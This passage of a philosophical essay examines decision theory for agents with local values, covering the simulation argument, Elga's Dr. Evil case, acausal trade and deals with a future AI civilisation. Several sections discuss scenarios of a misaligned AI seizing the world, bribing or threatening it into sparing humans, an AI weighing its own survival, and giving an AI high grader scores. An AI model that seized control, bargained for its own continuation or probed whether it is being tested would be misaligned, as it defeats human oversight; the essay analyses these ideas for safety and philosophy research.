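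The gnome is less useful to people who care about everyone. If it gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also counts both people's gains under tails, it tells someone who values the total to pay up to 80 cents for a $1 ticket. That counts the second person twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. Buying at 75 cents under this policy would lose 12.5 cents on average.

In the comments on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga suggests a reply for the egoist. The person who would have been in my cell if the coin had landed the other way shares only a cell number with me, and is no more me than the person in the next cell is. On this view, an egoist should stop at 1/2, but would still pay in a counterfactual mugging, because there both possible selves descend from the same past self. Beluga wonders whether both kinds of egoist are coherent, and Armstrong ends up with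 roughly that view when he divides selfishness into physical and psychological kinds. But Armstrong does not always keep to this division. He says that a selfish "presumptuous philosopher" would bet at even odds on which universe is real, but by his own account that holds only for a psychologically selfish one. A physically selfish one would accept the same extreme odds as a total altruist.

Another commenter points to an oddity in the lower price. Suppose an egoist who would pay up to 1/2 learns that she is in cell B. The remaining possibilities are tails (prior probability 1/2) and heads with the person in cell B (prior probability 1/4), so she should now pay up to 2/3. But learning that she was in cell C would have raised her price just as much, and her cell doesn't affect what the ticket pays.

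The same thing can happen to Ann. If she puts heads at 1/2 because she compares herself only with people who have exactly her evidence, she should decline to act. If she then learns her light cone's number in the atlas, whatever it is, heads falls to 1/4 and she should act. She can prevent this by continuing to count the copies in the other two light cones after she knows that she isn't in them. But she would then need a reason to count those people and not everyone else in the universe. If she counted everyone, and the universe's population did not depend on the coin, she would have put heads at 1/4 from the start.

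## The possibility that one's light cone is a simulation

In the examples so far, Ann's copies lived in separate regions of space and could not affect one another. But someone with all of Ann's memories might exist inside a computer simulation. The people running the simulation could change anything in the world she sees, which would undermine the premise that nobody outside her light cone can affect it. Even if she cared only about her light cone, she would have a reason to find out what those people wanted.

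### The simulation argument

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom 2003) gives the best-known reason for taking this possibility seriously. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run that simulation using at most about a millionth of its capacity for one second.

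Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to build such computers, f_I the fraction of the survivors that want to simulate histories like ours, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. The simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is then

f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred survives long enough to simulate people like us, one survivor in a hundred is interested in doing so, and each interested survivor runs a million simulations, then 100/101 of people like us, or about 99%, live in simulations. The number of simulations per interested survivor could be far larger than a million. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive that long, almost no survivors run such simulations, or almost everyone like us lives in one.

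The last step is to derive Ann's own credence from this share. Bostrom uses a weak principle of indifference, on which if Ann knows that x% of people like her are in a simulation, and has no evidence about whether she is one of them, she should be x% confident that she is. Similarly, if she knows that x% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, she should be x% confident that she carries it.

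The argument doesn't settle which of the three possibilities is true. Harris says in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has defended a probability of about 20% that we live in a simulation. The probability can also depend on which of the disputed rules for self-locating uncertainty we use. Suppose there is a 1% chance that simulators exist at all, and that if they do, they run a million copies of Ann alongside one unsimulated Ann. Under SIA, the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favor of her being simulated. Under SSA, if she compares herself only with her copies, her credence that she is simulated is about 1%. But if the world is so large that simulators certainly exist somewhere, and there are a million simulated Anns for every hundred unsimulated ones, both rules give odds of 10,000 to 1.

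Bostrom also writes that the simulators could store distant galaxies in a highly compressed form and fill in microscopic detail only when someone was about to look. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit her memory of it, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

### Which light cone is hers

If Ann lives in a simulation, "my light cone" could refer to two regions. One is her apparent light cone, the part of the simulated world that she could reach if the physics she knows were complete. The other is the light cone, in the host universe, of the computer running the simulation. Her actions change what the computer does, the people watching it may react, and the effects can spread as far as the host universe's physics allows.

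Taken literally, the definition of a light cone as whatever an agent can affect suggests that Ann's light cone is the host region. But Ann adopted her values while thinking about the stars she can see, and she may never have meant to include anything else. As with copies, we can ask what she would choose if the simulators offered to end a famine either in her world or in theirs. If she cares only about her apparent light cone, she should choose her own world even if the famine in theirs is a thousand times worse.

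Her reasons for having local values may suggest which reading fits her better. If she ignores distant places because she can't affect them, that reason doesn't apply to a host universe that she can affect. If she is attached to the world she grew up in, the apparent reading is more natural. A selfish person can avoid the question, because she wants a good life for herself, whether the simulators provide it in her present world or move her to another computer.

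How simulators could reward Ann depends on which of the two readings applies. If she cares only about her apparent light cone, ten planets in the host universe would be worth nothing to her, so the simulators would have to improve the simulation or keep it running longer.

Such rewards are probably small compared with what an unsimulated civilisation could achieve. As Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, points out, simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a computer at least as large as a planet. A simulated future full of thinking beings therefore has to be smaller than the host's own future. (This assumes that value depends on the minds that the computer actually runs. If Ann valued simulated galaxies at face value, the simulators could give her a few billion compressed ones at almost no cost, but few people would think a picture of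 a flourishing galaxy as good as a flourishing galaxy.)

### When a reward is worth its cost

Suppose Ann is considering an act that some simulators would reward. Let s be her credence that she lives in a simulation run by people who reward the act, r the value of the reward to her, and c what the act costs her if she is not in such a simulation. The expected gain from acting is s × r and the expected loss is (1 − s) × c, so she should act when

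s × r > (1 − s) × c.

Equivalently, the odds s/(1 − s) must be greater than c/r. In the table, r and c are fractions of the value of an unsimulated light cone. In both rows, s is 0.99 and c is one millionth.

| Reward | s × r | (1 − s) × c | Should she act? | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰, inside the simulation | 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ | No | About 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁵, in the host universe | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | Yes | About 9% |

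In the top row, the possible loss is 10,000 times the reward, so Ann needs odds of more than 10,000 to 1 that she will receive the reward, and 99 to 1 is far too low. In the bottom row, the reward is ten times the possible loss, so odds of more than 1 to 10 are enough.

Her credence in being simulated can be much higher than s, which counts only simulations whose owners would reward this act. If she is 99% confident that she lives in a simulation but thinks that only one simulator in five would reward the act, s is about 0.2. She should still act in the case in the bottom row. The formula slightly understates the case for acting, because it counts the full loss in simulations whose owners don't care what she does, and she probably has much less to lose there.

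A reward could also be the avoidance of a loss. Greene argues that a civilisation deciding whether to create simulation technology should consider the risk that doing so will get its own world terminated, and that experiments to detect whether we live in a simulation carry a similar risk. This would concern Ann on either reading of her light cone. But if she means the apparent one, she can lose at most whatever future the simulation would otherwise have had, so r may still be very small.

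She could also value her light cone by how well it goes as a proportion of how well it could have gone, which would make its size irrelevant. Doubling the length of a short simulation might then matter as much to her as doubling the part of a real universe that people get to settle, so even a modest extension could justify a considerable sacrifice. This is an unusual way to value things, though, because it treats one happy person in a world with room for two as equal to a billion in a world with room for two billion.

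### Higher stakes outside a simulation

One could object that Ann should act as if her world were not a simulation, because her choices matter most if it isn't. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's comparison with a man who believes he is Napoleon. Even if everyone else with that belief is in an asylum, he should act as Napoleon would, because a great deal depends on him if he is right. In the terms used above, c is large compared with r.

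Tomasik's reply concerns altruists who must choose between relieving suffering now and trying to shape the distant future. In a simplified example of his, there are four Earths that look alike from the inside. One is real, and three are simulations that will end soon. On average, the civilisations in this example go on to have 6.5 times as much experience in their futures as there is on Earth today. If there were no simulations, the future would therefore be 6.5 times as important as the present. But an inhabitant has only a one in four chance of being on the real Earth, which reduces the figure to about 1.6. (This leaves out how hard the future is to influence and how intense its experiences might be.)

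Making the future larger doesn't restore its advantage, because a larger future has room for more simulations. If the future were a thousand times as large and contained a thousand times as many simulated Earths, the figure would be 6,500/3,001, or about 2.2. So a larger future doesn't by itself give Ann a reason to act as if she were certain she had a chance to affect it.

Tomasik's full estimate still favours the distant future. If the future is vast, its importance relative to the present is about T × D/F. F is the fraction of all future computation, measured by how much experience it contains, that simulates planets at our stage. T is how many times more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the future than in the present, and D is the discount for how much harder this is. He guesses 10,000 for T, one thousandth for D and one millionth for F, which makes the distant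 future ten million times as important. He stresses that other plausible inputs could reverse the result. He also suggests that the future may contain more than 10³⁰ times as much experience as the present, so if there were no simulations, the same values of T and D would give a ratio above 10³¹.

He does the calculation in two ways and gets the same answer. In the first, the agent is a single person who doesn't know which Earth she is on. In the second, she chooses for all her copies at once and counts everything they achieve. Ann can use only the first method, but she still reaches the same answer as the altruist.

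The condition for accepting a reward simplifies in a similar way. Suppose there are N rewarded simulations of Ann for every unsimulated Ann, and she divides her credence equally among them. Then s is N/(N + 1), and the condition becomes

N × r > c.

An agent should act only if the rewards to all the simulated agents add up to more than the one unsimulated agent would lose by acting. In the top row of the table, 99 simulated Anns receive 10⁻¹⁰ each, for a total of about one hundredth of c. If 100,000 of them received the same reward, the total would be ten times c, and every Ann should act. The objection about higher stakes is therefore right only when the total reward is less than c, so pointing out how much an unsimulated agent could do isn't enough to establish it.

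### Simulators who want the opposite

Ann may also have no idea what the simulators want. If some would reward an act and others would reward refusing it, let s₁ and s₂ be her credences in living in each kind of simulation. When the rewards are equal, she should act if

(s₁ − s₂) × r > (1 − s₁ − s₂) × c.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ add up to 0.99, and r and c are as in the bottom row of the table. The difference between s₁ and s₂ then has to exceed only 0.001. She should act if she thinks the first kind of simulator has a 49.6% chance and the second a 49.4% chance, and refuse if she reverses those guesses.

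It seems unwise to base any decision on such a small difference, and the formula doesn't show how Ann could ever have evidence for it. Without some evidence about what the simulators are likely to want, she should probably treat the two possibilities as equally likely. The rewards then cancel out, and she should do whatever would be best if nobody were watching.

Tomasik doubts that we have much reason to try to help our simulators. If they are scientists who want to see how civilisations develop, Ann will help them whatever she does. Her world may also be one of a great many simulations, so what they learn from it might matter about as much as one response in a survey of 5,000 people. He adds that altruists might not want to help the simulators, whose values could be opposed to theirs. This last point wouldn't matter to Ann if she cared only about her apparent light cone, because she wouldn't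 care what the simulators did in the host universe.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Simulators can solve the problem of evidence by announcing what they want. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, describes how this could work on someone purely selfish. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

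The force can't do anything to Dr. Evil himself, and he doesn't care what happens to Dup. But he can't tell whether he is Dup. Elga argues that he should consider the two possibilities equally likely, and so should surrender unless he would accept an even chance of torture in order to destroy the Earth. The force threatens Dup to make Dr. Evil surrender, since the two will reason alike.

Elga supports the equal division with a series of cases about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss does not affect the duplication. Let a be the credence the man who wakes should have that he is Al. His credence in "heads, and I am Al" should be 0.1a, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" should be 0.9(1 − a).

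Now suppose he learns that one of these two combinations is true, without learning which. Elga argues that he should still give heads a 10% chance. If so, 0.1a must be a tenth of 0.1a + 0.9(1 − a), which holds only when a is one half. To show that heads should stay at 10%, Elga describes a variant in which the researchers let only one man wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. The man who wakes knows that one of the two combinations is true, but Elga says he has learned nothing relevant to the coin.

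In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that this derivation is circular. If the man is initially 90% confident that he is Al, waking would be strong evidence for heads, because Al wakes only after heads. His credence in heads would rise from 10% to 50%. Waking is no evidence about the coin only if he already considers the two identities equally likely.

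Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to the principle itself. He argues, among other things, that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, with risk, where they are known. If he is right, Dr. Evil may have no exact credence that he is Dup, and Ann may have no exact value of s. Even so, if torture would be ten times as bad for Dr. Evil as giving up his plan, he should surrender at any credence above one in eleven, so he doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 20% or 80%.

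Whether the threat works depends on the kind of selfishness he has. If he wanted the man on the moon to succeed, whoever he himself turned out to be, he would ignore the message, because even if he were Dup, refusing would hurt him but not the man he cared about. Simulators likewise have no leverage over an agent who cares only about one fixed, unsimulated region, unless they can do something for that region.

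### Paying an AI to spare the Earth

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a scheme with the same structure that uses rewards instead of threats. He imagines that an AI with goals people never intended takes over the world. In other Everett branches, or on similar planets elsewhere, people keep control of their AIs and settle much of the universe. He wants these successful civilisations to run many simulations of societies that are about to build such an AI.

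When a simulated AI takes over its world, the simulators watch what it does. If it leaves the humans on Earth alive and free, and rewrites its own code so that it always will, the simulators give it ten planets in the host universe. If it harms the humans, it can expect at most a server to run on. An AI that has just taken over an unsimulated Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing the humans, it gives up one planet if it is unsimulated and gains ten if it is simulated. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore spare them if its credence that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven.

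The AI must commit to sparing the humans before it is clever enough to find out which world it is in. Under Matolcsi's rules, an AI that starts testing whether its world is a simulation has failed. Without this rule, it would do better to investigate first and spare the humans only if someone would reward it for doing so.

He accepts that the AI could lose more than one planet by sparing the Earth, because galaxies would pass out of reach if doing so slowed its expansion. He puts the loss from a year's delay at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in a hundred million if rival civilisations are also expanding towards us. He thinks a successful civilisation would be willing to spend one part in ten million on such payments. By the formula for total spending, that would cover the larger loss if there were more than one successful civilisation for every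 ten that failed.

An offer of ten planets in the host universe appeals only to an AI that cares about that universe. But the simulators can find out what their AI wants, and Matolcsi proposes a separate offer for an AI that wants only to survive. If it spares the humans, it has a 50% chance of survival, and if it needlessly harms them, at most 25%. It could be certain of surviving by handing its world over to a successor that shares human goals. This AI is selfish in the same way as Dr. Evil. Suppose that sparing the humans would reduce its chance of survival by one percentage point if it were unsimulated. In a simulation, sparing them would raise its chance by at least 25 points, so it should spare them if its credence that it is in a simulation is above about 4%.

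In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Nate Soares, whose earlier arguments Matolcsi was answering, says that the number of simulations doesn't matter. For an AI that simply adds up planets, this follows from the formula N × r > c. A million simulations with a reward of ten planets each give it the same reason as one simulation with a reward of ten million, even if it cares only about its own light cone. The number does matter for an AI that wants to survive, because no reward can be larger than its own survival. If there were only one rewarded simulation for every million unsimulated AIs, no reward would be large enough to justify a one-percentage-point risk.

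### Whether anyone would pay

A civilisation that can hand over ten planets has already survived. The AIs it wants to influence are in places it can't reach, and giving up the planets does nothing for anyone nearby. If its members had purely local values, they would keep the planets. The scheme can give an agent with local values a reason to act, but only if the civilisation's members have wider values or earlier people managed to bind them to the deal.

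Matolcsi is afraid now that an AI will kill everyone he knows, and he wants to commit his future self to paying while he still feels this way. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replied that nothing we can do today would bind people in the far future. He said that an adult would ignore a solemn promise he had made as a child to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep the promise if it concerned only one part in a hundred million of his fortune. Wei Dai doubted this too, because a small fraction of our money matters little to us only when we run out of good ways to spend it, and people who use their resources directly for their ultimate goals may always have good uses for more.

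Another commenter pointed out that the AI also won't know whether the promise will be kept. If it thinks there's a 50% chance that it will be, it should expect five planets on average, and it should still spare the humans if its credence in being in one of these simulations is above one in six.

A promise made today, unlike a decision made after the fact, would also be in the past of both the civilisations that succeed and the AIs that take over, so an AI could read it. Matolcsi says that giving future AIs this evidence was his main reason for writing. Someone who accepts only causal decision theory and cares about both kinds of future could therefore have a reason to make the promise if she could make it binding. Once the futures have separated, she would have no such reason to keep it.

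Soares doubts that there are enough successful civilisations to trade on behalf of those that fail. If our survival depended on 75 independent quantum accidents, each with an even chance, there would be one surviving branch for every 4 × 10²² or so that failed. The survivors would then struggle to obtain even a single star for the others if they traded away everything they had. Matolcsi replies that the trade could be made by branches that separated from ours two centuries ago, rather than at the last minute, or by any civilisation similar enough to have the same idea. Soares thinks this makes their motives less certain, because the people with the closest ties to us almost all die in the same disaster, and those further away would have to care about evolved species in general.

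Another commenter suggests that an AI that has taken over could run its own simulations to convince its younger self that it is probably not in a human simulation. If humanity rarely won, the AI would have far more resources for this than humanity. Matolcsi answers that most of the resources would go to rewarding the simulated AIs, not to running the simulations, and that he doesn't expect such an AI to offer more than people who badly want to save the Earth. Simulations that offer no reward shouldn't affect the younger AI's choice anyway. They reduce its credence that it is in a human simulation and that it is unsimulated by the same factor, so the comparison between N × r and c stays the same. An older AI with purely local values would also have no reason to run the simulations, because its younger self has already made its choice.

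### Bargains that need no simulation

Matolcsi regards his scheme as a form of *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't affect one another each do what the other wants because each expects the other to do the same. Two civilisations could make such a trade by writing proofs about each other instead of running simulations. This would use much less computing power, and neither civilisation would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

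Payor's lemma shows that this kind of reasoning need not go on forever. Let X be the statement that both civilisations cooperate, and suppose each adopts the rule "cooperate if I can prove that X would be true if X were provable." If X is provable, then so is the statement "if X is provable, X is true", because if X can be proved, so can the claim that X follows from any other statement. The rule's condition is then met, so both cooperate and X is true. This argument proves that X is true if X is provable, which is what the rule requires. Both civilisations therefore cooperate, without either having simulated the other.

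For agents with universe-wide values, this may be the better method. It offers much less to Ann, because a civilisation that simulates her can affect a version of her, while one that only reasons about her can't affect her light cone. If advanced civilisations find that proofs take fewer resources and seldom run simulations, s falls, and Ann has less reason to do what they want.

Tom Davidson argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that anyone simulating our period would be helping with acausal trade, whatever their original purpose. Our time comes just before civilisation can make binding deals. A simulation of it would show who ends up with power after human-level AI arrives, what they value, and whether they are willing to trade. People who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours who wanted to trade.

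Some commenters were not persuaded. One called the step about selling weak, since people produce information that would be useful to others far more often than they sell it. Another pointed out that someone might run such simulations late in a universe's history, after all the trading decisions had been made. Wei Dai thought we can't yet be very sure that acausal trade makes sense, and that even if it does, the people simulating us might follow a decision theory that rejects it or find that we have nothing they want.

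He also saw an incentive to free-ride. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can only simulate a sample and trade on the basis of averages. A civilisation that gives nothing therefore still benefits from those that never simulated it. One reply was that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated a million times on average. A civilisation's simulators could then reward it only if they had seen it being generous to the civilisations it simulated.

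Davidson's claim would give Ann some evidence about what simulators want, but it doesn't follow that they would reward her for providing it. In Matolcsi's scheme, the reward goes to the simulated agent. By contrast, a trader who runs a simulation for information wants to know what the original civilisation will do, and rewards that civilisation by promoting its values in the host universe. If Ann is in the simulation and cares about the host universe, she may still benefit. For example, if she wants to relieve suffering, the trader may relieve some there. If she cares only about her apparent light cone, or only about herself, she gains nothing unless the trader also improves the simulation.

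Davidson adds that trade through simulations can work even for agents who follow causal decision theory. This is true of an agent who might be in the simulation, because her actions there cause the simulators to reward her. But the simulators still need a reason to reward her once they know they are not the ones being tested. An updateless agent might have such a reason, and so might an evidential reasoner who cares about distant outcomes.

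Matolcsi considers what people should do now if they think they may be in a simulation. One argument for assuming we are not is that an unsimulated civilisation could settle a whole universe, while a simulated one might receive a few planets at most. He finds this unconvincing because the host universe could be vastly larger than ours, so that a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything we can see. In the terms used above, r could be greater than one. But he doesn't know what the simulators would reward, and his only guess is that they value ordinary moral behaviour. He tentatively concludes that the possibility of being in a simulation shouldn't really change what people do.

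## Cooperation with a future AI civilisation in the same light cone

Ann could have a reason to act for distant places even without simulators, because someone in her own light cone who cares about those places could pay her to. Some people on Earth already care about what happens outside their light cone, and the case against cooperating at a distance wrongly assumes that nobody nearby does.

Suppose Ann's neighbour Cleo has universe-wide values and accepts ECL. She wants Ann to spend a day on a project that agents beyond the event horizon would value. The day costs Ann $100, and the project is worth nothing to her because those agents can't give her anything she wants. It is worth $300 to Cleo, because her decision to fund it is evidence that distant agents will fund things she cares about. Both gain at any price between $100 and $300. Ann can accept without any opinion about decision theory.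 She does the work for the money, so it isn't evidence about what distant agents will do, whereas Cleo's decision to pay correlates with theirs.

Few people accept ECL, so Ann shouldn't expect many such offers. Nguyen's second exception concerned a future AI on Earth, which might be a far richer partner. An AI civilisation that began here could come to control much of our light cone, hold universe-wide values and trade acausally with distant agents. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden expects such later actors to be better placed for ECL than people are now, because they will know much more about which values exist elsewhere and will face immediate decisions about what to do with the universe. The AI civilisation's wealth would also be inside Ann's light cone, so she could benefit from it.

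### Helping first and hoping for a return

People can't sign a contract with a future AI civilisation as they can with each other, because it doesn't exist yet. They would have to help it before it could help them in return.

Suppose people give up 1 unit of local value now to make the AI a better partner for distant agents. The AI gains 5 by its own values, and later returns 2 units of local value with probability q. People can expect to gain 2q − 1, so the exchange is worthwhile for them only if q is more than one half. The AI's gain of 5 matters to them only because it might make the AI willing to reciprocate.

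This assumes that people who don't help get nothing. If the AI would give them the 2 units anyway with probability r, helping is worth 2(q − r) − 1. If the AI is 90% likely to give the 2 units to people who helped it and 60% likely to give them to people who didn't, helping returns an extra 0.6 units on average for the 1 unit they give up, so they should keep it.

The probability q must also account for everything that has to happen before the AI can reciprocate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI civilisation comes to control much of the light cone, a 40% chance that it then holds universe-wide values and accepts ECL, and a 50% chance that it then reciprocates. With these invented figures q is 0.1, and people would need a return of more than 10 units for each unit they give. An AI civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily return that much. If it would return a thousand units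 for one, a q of just over one in a thousand would be enough (with r at zero). But only a large return can make up for a low probability here, because there is only one partner that can reciprocate.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden mentions two ways people could help a future AI. They could try to keep spite, or an unwillingness to compromise, out of its values. They could also try to stop it from making bad decisions early on, for example in a "commitment race", where each party hurries to bind itself before the others do.

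Stopping an AI from making a bad decision is more clearly a favour than changing its values, because an AI that avoids a rash commitment is better off by the values it already had. If people change its values, it is hard to say which AI they have benefited, and the resulting AI may feel no more indebted to them than people feel to evolution for making them sociable.

The help may also fail. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* mentions "weird acausal reasons" to make AI from Earth a nice "acausal citizen", and describes one approach as trying many crude interventions on AI systems in the hope that one works. Such help gives the AI only a chance of gaining 5, and the AI is unlikely to repay a gain it never received.

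### An agreement that someone can enforce

If someone could make the AI keep a promise to repay, q might be close to 1. A court can force Cleo to repay, but no court could force a civilisation that controlled most of the reachable galaxies to do so. People would have to bind the AI while they still had power over it, perhaps by building in a commitment it could not remove.

People could also help in instalments. Suppose they split their help into ten parts, each of which requires them to give up 0.1, and wait for a return of 0.2 before providing the next. They never risk more than 0.1 at a time. But the AI has a reason to reciprocate only while it still wants another part, so it has no such reason after the tenth. If both sides know in advance which part is the last, people won't provide it, so the AI has no reason to reciprocate for the ninth, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier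 part. Instalments work best if the AI never knows when it will next need people, but a civilisation of this kind would probably come to know that it would never need them again.

The AI that promises to cooperate may not be the one that later has the power to do so. A post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about deals with AIs argues that two misaligned AIs are unlikely to share goals if training in effect draws each one's goals at random from a wide range compatible with good performance. An AI is misaligned if its values differ greatly from what its makers intended. One commenter doubted that the post's claim was obvious. If the claim is right, a promise from an early AI is weak evidence about what a later, more powerful AI will do, unless the early one can bind its successors.

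Several proposals for agreements with AI systems involve people paying AIs. Wiblin, a podcast host, summarises an argument that teaching AIs to be averse to risk could make takeover much less likely, because a risk-averse AI would prefer a guaranteed modest payout to a gamble on ruling the world. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of seizing 100 units of resources, and people offer it 5 units for certain if it doesn't try. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would refuse, because it values the gamble at 10 and the offer at 5, while an AI that values the square root of the amount would accept, because it values the gamble at 1 and the offer at about 2.2.

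Some forms of cooperation don't require anyone to trust a promise. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI things it wants that take little to provide, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. For instance, if it wants a high score from a grader, they can give it one immediately. The proposal also requires that doing this not make the AI less useful or substantially risk making its goals more ambitious.

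Neither proposal is a very good fit for the trade Ann needs. An AI that wants only a high score has no use for better partners beyond the event horizon. An AI with universe-wide values might, but if it also adds up value without limit, a modest guaranteed gain won't tempt it much. So the AIs that are easiest to make deals with often have the least to gain from this kind of help. An AI could have universe-wide values and still be risk-averse, and that combination looks the most promising for Ann.

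People's own promises are hard to believe too, because once they had kept control of the future, nothing would force them to spend resources on goals they found pointless. The Redwood Research post suggests that they might keep their promises anyway, because a civilisation that broke its promises would "decorrelate" itself from civilisations that keep theirs, and would discourage those civilisations from trading with it through ECL. A commenter questioned how anyone could decorrelate themselves from another civilisation, but the argument can be made without that word. On the evidential view, breaking a promise is evidence that similar civilisations break theirs.

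This news would matter to an AI with universe-wide values but not to people with purely local values, who gain nothing from distant trade. The argument therefore makes the AI's promise to people more credible than their promise to it. How much more credible depends on what the AI takes its choice to be evidence about. If it expects distant AIs to treat promises to their makers separately from bargains with one another, it can break its promise to people without learning anything bad about those bargains.

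### Repayment as evidence

Without a promise, the AI might still repay because its choice correlates with people's. People deciding whether to help could take their own helpfulness as evidence that the AI will repay, just as Ann took her cooperation as evidence about her copy's. But unlike Ann's copy, the AI will know what the other side did when it chooses. If it reasons evidentially and updates on what it knows, repaying gives it no new evidence about people's choice. It would then give up 2 units and gain nothing, so people who foresee this should not expect to receive them.

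Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory) describes a case that offers a way round this. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that person has paid. Carol is on Alice's right, so Alice already has good evidence about what Carol did, and paying Carol tells her little more about it. But only Bob, on Alice's left, can pay Alice, and she has no evidence yet about what he does. If the three reason alike, Alice's paying Carol is evidence that Bob pays Alice.

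Finnveden generalises this to a rule that evidential reasoners benefit the agents who think they can influence the reasoners, whether or not the reasoners can influence those agents in return. He thinks the rule requires a closed circle, in which each agent thinks she can influence the next. People and the AI don't form such a circle by themselves, because people may be able to influence the AI, but the AI can't influence people whose choice it has already seen.

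Distant people could give our AI a reason to repay us for making it a good partner. Suppose that a great many other planets have produced AI civilisations, that the people on each had to decide whether to make their AI a good partner, and that our AI hasn't seen what they chose. If AIs make such decisions alike, and people are fairly good at predicting what their AIs will do, then our AI's repaying us is evidence that other AIs repay, and so that people elsewhere expected repayment and made their AIs good partners. Our AI would gain from having better partners to trade with. Suppose there are a million such planets, and repaying us loses our AI 1 unit of value by its own standards. If repaying raises the probability that each planet's AI is a good partner by 0.001, and each extra good partner is worth 0.01 units, our AI's expected gain is 10 units, so it should repay.

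Ann would then get her 2 units because the AI cares about what happened on planets she doesn't care about. The numbers are invented, however, and one of them is probably too generous. The AI will know a lot about how people on Earth behaved, which is good evidence about how people behave in general. Given that knowledge, its own choice may provide very little further evidence.

Human and AI decisions may also correlate only weakly. Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about distant misaligned AIs than about distant aliens, because AIs' minds and the situations in which they are likely to make decisions probably differ more from ours than aliens' do. He discusses whether human choices are analogous to AI choices in a separate post. He is unsure whether ECL gives people any reason to care about such AIs' values, but he thinks further reflection could make cooperating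 with them seem as reasonable as cooperating with evolved beings.

Ann's local values further weaken the correlation between her decision and the AI's. When Finnveden counts the civilisations that someone with universe-wide values can influence, he leaves out those with purely local preferences, because nothing in their situation corresponds to that person's reason for cooperating. Similarly, Ann asks whether she will get anything back inside her light cone, while the AI asks whether repayment serves its aims anywhere. These are different decisions, even if both accept the same decision theory. Nobody can measure the correlation directly, so it isn't obvious how Ann and the AI could settle a disagreement about it.

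DiGiovanni thinks his doubts about ECL probably apply to advanced superintelligences as well as to humans and early AIs. If so, the AI may see little value in becoming a better partner for distant agents, which would remove the gain that was supposed to make the cooperation worthwhile.

### A policy of rewarding earlier help

An updateless AI would follow whichever policy looked best before it knew whether people would help. Suppose again that the AI gains 5 from being helped and loses 1 by returning the help. A policy of returning help is then worth 4 times the chance that people help an AI that follows it, compared with 5 times the chance that they help an AI whose policy is never to return help.

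| How well people can guess the AI's policy | Chance of help if it repays | Chance of help if it never repays | Value of repaying | Value of never repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Slightly | 45% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Well | 80% | 10% | 3.2 | 0.5 |

The AI should repay only if repaying makes help at least a quarter more likely. So if people would help anyway, out of kindness or for their own safety, even an updateless AI has no reason of this sort to reward them. Ann has the best claim to repayment if she would have refused to help an AI that she expected not to repay her.

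Cooperation with a future AI civilisation is closer to ordinary acausal trade than to ECL. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that in ordinary acausal trade an agent usually wants to verify that the other side is cooperating, while in ECL she doesn't. Here, people would have to predict the policy of a civilisation that doesn't exist yet. They have some advantages over someone trying to predict what aliens would do, because they design the AI's ancestors and can test them. But an AI that is still weak has a strong incentive to look generous, and its later versions may change the traits that people tested.

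It is also unclear why the AI would be updateless. Finnveden argues that an evidential AI would do something more limited than make itself updateless, even though updateless agents often do better. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can choose an updateless program or one that always keeps the dollar. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose an updateless program, and that if he does, it will almost certainly act as hers does.

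Alice's updateless program would pay if it could decide for itself, because it calculates that paying is worth about $4. But Alice doesn't think her choice of program is evidence about what Bob chooses or what his program does, so she picks the program that keeps the dollar. According to Finnveden, an evidential agent wants its successor to benefit those the agent itself was correlated with when it chose the successor, and doesn't care about new correlations the successor might have.

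People who help an AI early may go unrewarded. If an AI that follows evidential decision theory learns what they did before it rewrites itself, their choice is already settled from its point of view, so it has no reason to make its successor reward them. An AI trained on human writing might well learn what they did from its training data. They would have a stronger claim to a reward if the AI adopted a policy of rewarding helpers before it learned what they did, or if its makers built that policy in from the start.

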